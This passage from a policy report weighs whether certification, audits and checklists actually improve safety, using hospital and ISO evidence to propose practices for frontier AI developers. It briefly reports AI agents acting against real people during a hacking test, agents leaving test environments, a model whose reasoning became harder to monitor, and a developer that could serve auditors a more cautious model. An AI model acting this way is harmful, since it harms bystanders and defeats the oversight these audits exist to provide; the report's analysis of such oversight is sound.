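The benefits of certification also seem to take years to appear. In the first group of Ontario firms, the reduction without COVID-19 claims was 5% in the first year and 15% in the fourth, and only the fourth-year figure was statistically significant. Most studies of ISO 14001 that looked at timing also found that the standard worked better in companies that had held it for longer. A frontier developer will replace its models several times in four years. Habits such as reporting bad results promptly or giving a safety officer the authority to delay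 a release would survive these changes, but a test or filter built for an old model might not.

### ISO/IEC 42001 itself

No outcome study like these seems to exist yet for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is only three years old, which is hardly enough time for one. The OHSAS 18001 study used more than twenty years of records.

A study of ordinary business users of AI could begin fairly soon. Certification bodies could share the dates of their certificates, as ten of them did for OHSAS 18001, and researchers could match certified companies with similar ones that certify later or not at all. They would still lack data on outcomes. American workplaces must answer a government survey about injuries, and large factories must report their toxic emissions, but no agency collects comparable figures on wrong or harmful decisions by AI systems. The new incident-reporting laws will not fill that gap because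 they cover only serious incidents.

To study frontier developers, researchers would have to use an outcome they can measure several times a year instead of catastrophes. They could ask outside experts to attack each new model, record how long its safeguards last, and see whether that time grows faster at developers after they are certified than at uncertified developers. With so few developers, one unusual company could determine the result, as one workplace probably did in the Korean figures for deaths.

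## Ways to keep compliance tied to safety

Two studies of the surgical safety checklist show how much can depend on the way an organisation adopts a safety tool. A surgical team confirms the checklist's 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) found that deaths fell by nearly half after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced it. Ontario's health ministry then required all the province's hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant fall in deaths there.

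| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |
| Source of the figures on use | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | The hospitals' own reports |

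Both studies compared patients before and after the checklist arrived, and neither had a control group of hospitals without it.

### Why the results differ

The eight hospitals put far more work into the checklist than Ontario required. Each had a local leader, management support and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the checklist, the leaders received information about their own hospital's weaknesses, and the main researchers visited every site. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran training or a special programme.

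Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the study, thought such figures unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In the eight-hospital study, teams carried out all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. Unlike the Ontario figure, the 57% measures the care that patients received.

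Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. Selection probably explains much of that pattern, since a team with a dying patient has little time to complete a checklist.

Four clinicians criticized the Ontario study in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* Two of them had led the Toronto part of the eight-hospital study, so they were defending their own work. The four argued that Urbach and colleagues had measured the effect too early, that nobody audited the compliance reports, that some surgeons treated the checklist dismissively, and that the many low-risk operations hid any benefit for riskier ones.

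The complaint about auditing is strong. The one about timing is weaker, because Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week of use and still found a large drop, whereas Urbach and colleagues waited three months. Low-risk operations don't explain the result, because the change in deaths among patients admitted to hospital, from 1.71% to 1.58%, was also not significant. A p-value of 0.07 means that a useless checklist would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time. The critics misread it as 93% confidence that about 70 patients had died because they lacked the checklist.

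The checklist may simply be less effective than the first study suggested. People often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. The four hospitals in richer countries also had less room to improve, and their death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, so they rule out a halving but not a modest benefit. Whichever explanation is right, the ministry could not have learned from a 98% compliance rate whether surgery had become safer.

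### Starting from the risks

A company can build its crosswalk from risks by listing how its model could cause severe harm, choosing controls for each risk, and only then noting which requirements those controls meet. The table can then include a risk that no law or standard addresses. Such a risk would never appear in the usual crosswalk, because most companies start with a requirement and look for a practice that meets it.

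The UK's AI Security Institute provided an example in August 2026. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's tests of hacking ability. A table built only from requirements about releasing models would have no row for harm during a test.

The evidence for starting from risks rather than requirements is indirect. The leaders in the eight-hospital study began with their own hospitals' weaknesses, but so much else changed at the same time that nobody can isolate the effect. The method also requires a second table, since the lawyers still need one that starts from the requirements. A company can game the method by leaving an awkward risk off its list, so an outsider should compare the list with competitors' frameworks and published incidents.

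### Deciding in advance what failure looks like

A developer can add a column to its mapping that states, for each control, what result would show that the control had failed. Staff fill it in before they run the control. The invented company from the worked example might write:

| Control | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|
| Weapons trial | The 95% range for the model's gain extends past 15 points |
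| Filter on dangerous requests | Outside experts get around it in under ten hours |
| Two approvals for access to model weights | Anyone gains access with only one |

By the first of these conditions, the company's second trial failed, because its range reached about 16 points.

Ontario's reporting rule had no such condition. A hospital could report 99% compliance whether its complications rose or fell. Urbach and colleagues found that complications rose significantly at three of the 101 hospitals and fell significantly at six. Chance alone would produce two or three of each.

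A failure condition is useful only if the control can detect a failure. Staff can check this with little effort by planting known faults, such as 20 dangerous requests that the filter should block. If the filter misses five, the test has exposed a weakness that policy documents would not have revealed. Even if it blocks all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

A team can cheat by choosing a condition so extreme that no result will ever meet it, or by rewriting the condition after a bad result. Filing a dated copy with the board or a regulator prevents the team from rewriting it without anyone noticing, but someone outside the team still has to ask why the limit is ten hours and not a hundred.

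### Testing again without warning

Unannounced audits can catch companies that comply only when they expect a check. If a company follows its own rules only in the 30 days before a scheduled audit, the auditor will see a company that complies, but an auditor who arrives on a random day has a 92% chance (335/365) of coming outside that period. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated auditors' pollution readings without warning the plants, and the auditors' reports became much more truthful, though the reform also assigned auditors at random and paid them centrally.

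The evidence from hospital inspections is less encouraging. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* cites a Danish trial by Ehlers and colleagues, in which unannounced inspections were no better at detecting problems than announced ones. Australia nevertheless made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals after its own trial in 2017. America's main hospital accreditor had adopted unannounced visits in 2006 on the premise that they were the "right thing to do".

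Surprise inspections probably help most when a company could quickly hide the problem. A week's notice is enough for staff to tidy their records but not to repair a badly designed procedure, which an inspector would find anyway. The Gujarat colleges also took a fresh measurement with an instrument, which is harder to influence than an inspector's impression.

A regulator could buy access to a frontier model through an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the developer's published tests. This would make it harder for the model to detect an auditor. Quarterly retesting is easier to organise, but the developer knows roughly when to prepare. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office already has the legal power to run its own evaluations in the EU. A developer could cheat by identifying the testers' accounts and giving them a more cautious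 version of the model, so testers would need to vary their accounts and behaviour.

Tests inside a company are riskier and more disruptive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that access to technical information improves an audit but increases the security risk, and that frequent audits slow down the development and safety teams.

Permanent inspectors would remove the need for surprise visits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with similar access to the companies' own risk teams. Hungary has proposed something similar for EU officials. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that such evaluators would go to staff drinks on Fridays and become reluctant to criticise people who were almost friends. Rotating them would help, but few people have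 the skills for the job.

### Publishing scope, exclusions and findings

Ontario published every hospital's compliance rate, but publication alone did not tie compliance to safety. The published information also has to include details that could justifiably embarrass someone. For an AI audit, these include what the auditor examined, what the company excluded, every finding, and how many times staff ran each test. The number of runs matters because staff may have reported only the best result.

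Publication rules can also encourage silence, as New York's hiring law may have done by letting employers decide whether they had to publish at all. Requiring every developer to publish at least its scope and exclusions makes silence harder.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

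Chiodo's position would force evaluators to publish some dangerous instructions or leave them out of the report. A better arrangement would give a regulator the full text and have the regulator, not the company, approve each redaction. The public could then see how many passages were missing and why. The regulator would need secure systems and staff who understand the material. A company could still hide a finding by keeping the subject out of the audit's scope.

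### Reopening the mapping after an incident or a new model

After the August incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. On 1 October, it announced that it had made the changes and could resume most testing, with more security work still to come. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and correcting an incident form would not have addressed the doubt the incident cast on that choice.

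This is one organisation's account of its own conduct, and it is too early to know whether the new controls work. The account does show that the institute gave up some of its most important tests for several weeks. That loss would be harder on a developer racing competitors.

Waiting for serious incidents also wastes information from near misses, which are more common. The British government plans to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A developer might reopen the relevant rows whenever an agent leaves its test environment, even if it does no damage.

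Companies can avoid a review by calling an incident an "anomaly" or a new model an "update". They can also hold the review but sign every row again unchanged. Triggers that staff can measure, such as a new tool or a set increase in computing power, make relabelling harder. Requiring fresh evidence for every row that the change affects could prevent empty reviews.

### Protecting staff who disagree

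Employees often know about a weak test long before an auditor does. A protected channel lets them report it to someone outside their chain of command, such as a board member or a regulator, without losing their jobs. Illinois protects some staff in this way. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in AI rules. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has urged developers to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers.

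These calls for protection are not evidence that complaint channels prevent accidents. The history of American employment law is a reason for caution, because employers often benefited in court from having a grievance procedure that no judge had examined. In a policy document, a channel that sends complaints to the manager who caused them would look the same as one that works.

The surgical checklist instead makes asking for concerns a normal part of the operation. Before the first cut, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each review possible problems aloud, so a nurse doesn't have to interrupt a surgeon to mention missing equipment. A release meeting could do the same, with each test leader giving the best reason to delay before the most senior person speaks. This would take only a few minutes, though people can recite a harmless concern as easily as they can tick a box. Haynes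 and colleagues could not measure how consistently the surgical teams held their briefings, so we don't know how much they contributed.

### Safety cases with an appointed critic

The Nimrod safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe, missed the danger despite having an independent adviser. An appointed critic has the more specific job of writing the strongest case that the system is not safe enough. The board then receives the critic's text unedited, along with the team's reply.

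A critic at the invented company could have made several objections to the release: the second trial was too small to rule out a gain of 15 points, nobody had attacked the filters, and engineers had made the safeguards cover the exact task the trial used. Finding these objections requires somebody whose job is to look for them, but no secret knowledge.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes a trade-off in choosing auditors that also applies to choosing the critic. Employees pose less of a security risk but may be less independent than outsiders. A company could also appoint a junior employee, or a friendly consultant who raises only objections that the team has already answered. One check is to count how many objections led to a new test or a changed decision. There is little direct evidence yet on how effective appointed critics are at AI companies,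 so the argument rests mainly on cases like Nimrod, in which everyone was looking for reasons to say yes.

### Warning signs that a board or regulator could count

Each sign in this table can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate and not a verdict.

| Warning sign | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Audits never find anything | Consecutive audits with no findings | The company is well run |
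| Controls have never delayed a release | Releases that a control delayed, restricted or changed | No model has come near a threshold |
| Staff create evidence just before the audit | Share of the year's records from the last 30 days | The task is due once a year |
| Reported compliance is almost perfect | Difference between the reported rate and a spot check | Software enforces the step |
| Nobody uses the dissent channel | Concerns that staff raised, and decisions that changed as a result | Staff speak up in meetings |
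| Results cluster just inside a limit | Share of scores within a tenth of the threshold | Engineers stop improving once they pass |

If staff produce records steadily through the year, about 8% of them (30/365) should date from the 30 days before the audit. A figure of 60% would suggest that staff are doing the work because of the audit. Suppose a thorough auditor finds at least one fault 70% of the time, even at a good company. If the audits are independent, five clean ones in a row would then happen about once in 400 times (0.3^5). They may not be independent, because the same auditor can overlook the same fault every year.

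The board should not turn these counts into targets. Managers who need one finding per audit can leave a small mistake for the auditor to discover, and managers who need a delayed release can postpone one by a day. The counts are more useful for deciding where to run the unannounced tests.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

All these safeguards depend on someone being able to say that a company has fallen short, and people disagree about how precisely the law should define falling short. If the law fixes the size of the weapons trial, compliance is easy to check, but the figure may soon be out of date. A word like "appropriate" lasts longer but lets the company decide how much is enough.

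Detailed rules can also lose the support of the people who have to follow them, even if each rule is sensible. *Accreditation as a management tool* describes a compulsory accreditation programme for Danish public hospitals that began in 2009 with 104 standards, reduced to 82 in 2012. Critics said that it consumed resources and left less time for patients, and it ended in 2015 after an intense political debate.

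Timing makes the choice harder in AI. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. They see California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. But a vague framework produces little evidence, because nobody can tell whether the company followed it or whether following it helped. So even a law meant mainly to gather evidence needs some detailed requirements about what companies record and report.

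### Britain's plan to develop practices first

The UK is trying to develop technical practices before they become standards. In September 2026, the prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. On 12 October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute would contribute. The institute plans to work with developers and others on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but does not seek to impose requirements. It argues that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model.

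This order has a practical advantage. Engineers can try a method and drop it within months if it fails, whereas Europe's standards bodies took years and missed their deadlines. The institute has also tested frontier models for three years, so it can compare methods across companies.

Its weakness is that the companies can withdraw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute has no legal power to make them share their models. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access and support other testers more. Its free testing software, Inspect, could become a common tool, and the national accreditation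 service could certify testing firms that meet the institute's requirements.

Practices that companies help write may also be weak, but the EU Code and the Illinois Act could still give them legal weight by referring to best practice.

In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that government, which is accountable to Parliament, should make the decisions the institute can't about which risks society accepts. The committee also lists the lack of powers to obtain models or stop their release as a gap. This suggests a sensible division of labour, since engineers are best placed to say how to measure whether a model helps with weapons, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much help is tolerable.

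### Making developers disclose their judgements

Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a judgement that technical evidence can't settle. Developers would report what they decided at each point and why. The law would leave the decisions to developers, but they could no longer choose which ones to report.

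One of Martino Lena's examples concerns OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a dangerous request during a capability test, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so it risked overestimating the model's abilities and not missing them. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30:

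- Counting refusals as successes gives (40 + 30) / 100 = 70%.
- Leaving them out gives 40 / 70 = 57%.
- Counting them as failures gives 40 / 100 = 40%.

The model would cross a 50% threshold under the first two methods but not the third. OpenAI chose the cautious method and disclosed it, but Martino Lena objects that no rule required OpenAI to do so, and that the document does not distinguish this choice from a technical detail.

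Another example is OpenAI's decision to release the same model even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better science could measure that loss more accurately but could not by itself establish how much is acceptable.

If every developer answered the same questions, the AI Office could see which company's answers were unusual and ask it to explain them. That would make broad principles easier to enforce, because the public, or at least an official, would see when a firm set itself a low standard. The list of questions would also be easier to update than a set of fixed limits.

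The proposal is untested, and developers could respond with polished paragraphs that justify whatever they had already decided. Comparing companies' responses offers some protection, unless they all copy one another's wording. The AI Office could also ask each company which alternative it rejected and what result that alternative would have produced, as in the three percentages above. An official could then see whether the choice had changed the release decision, which a company would find hard to hide with polished writing.
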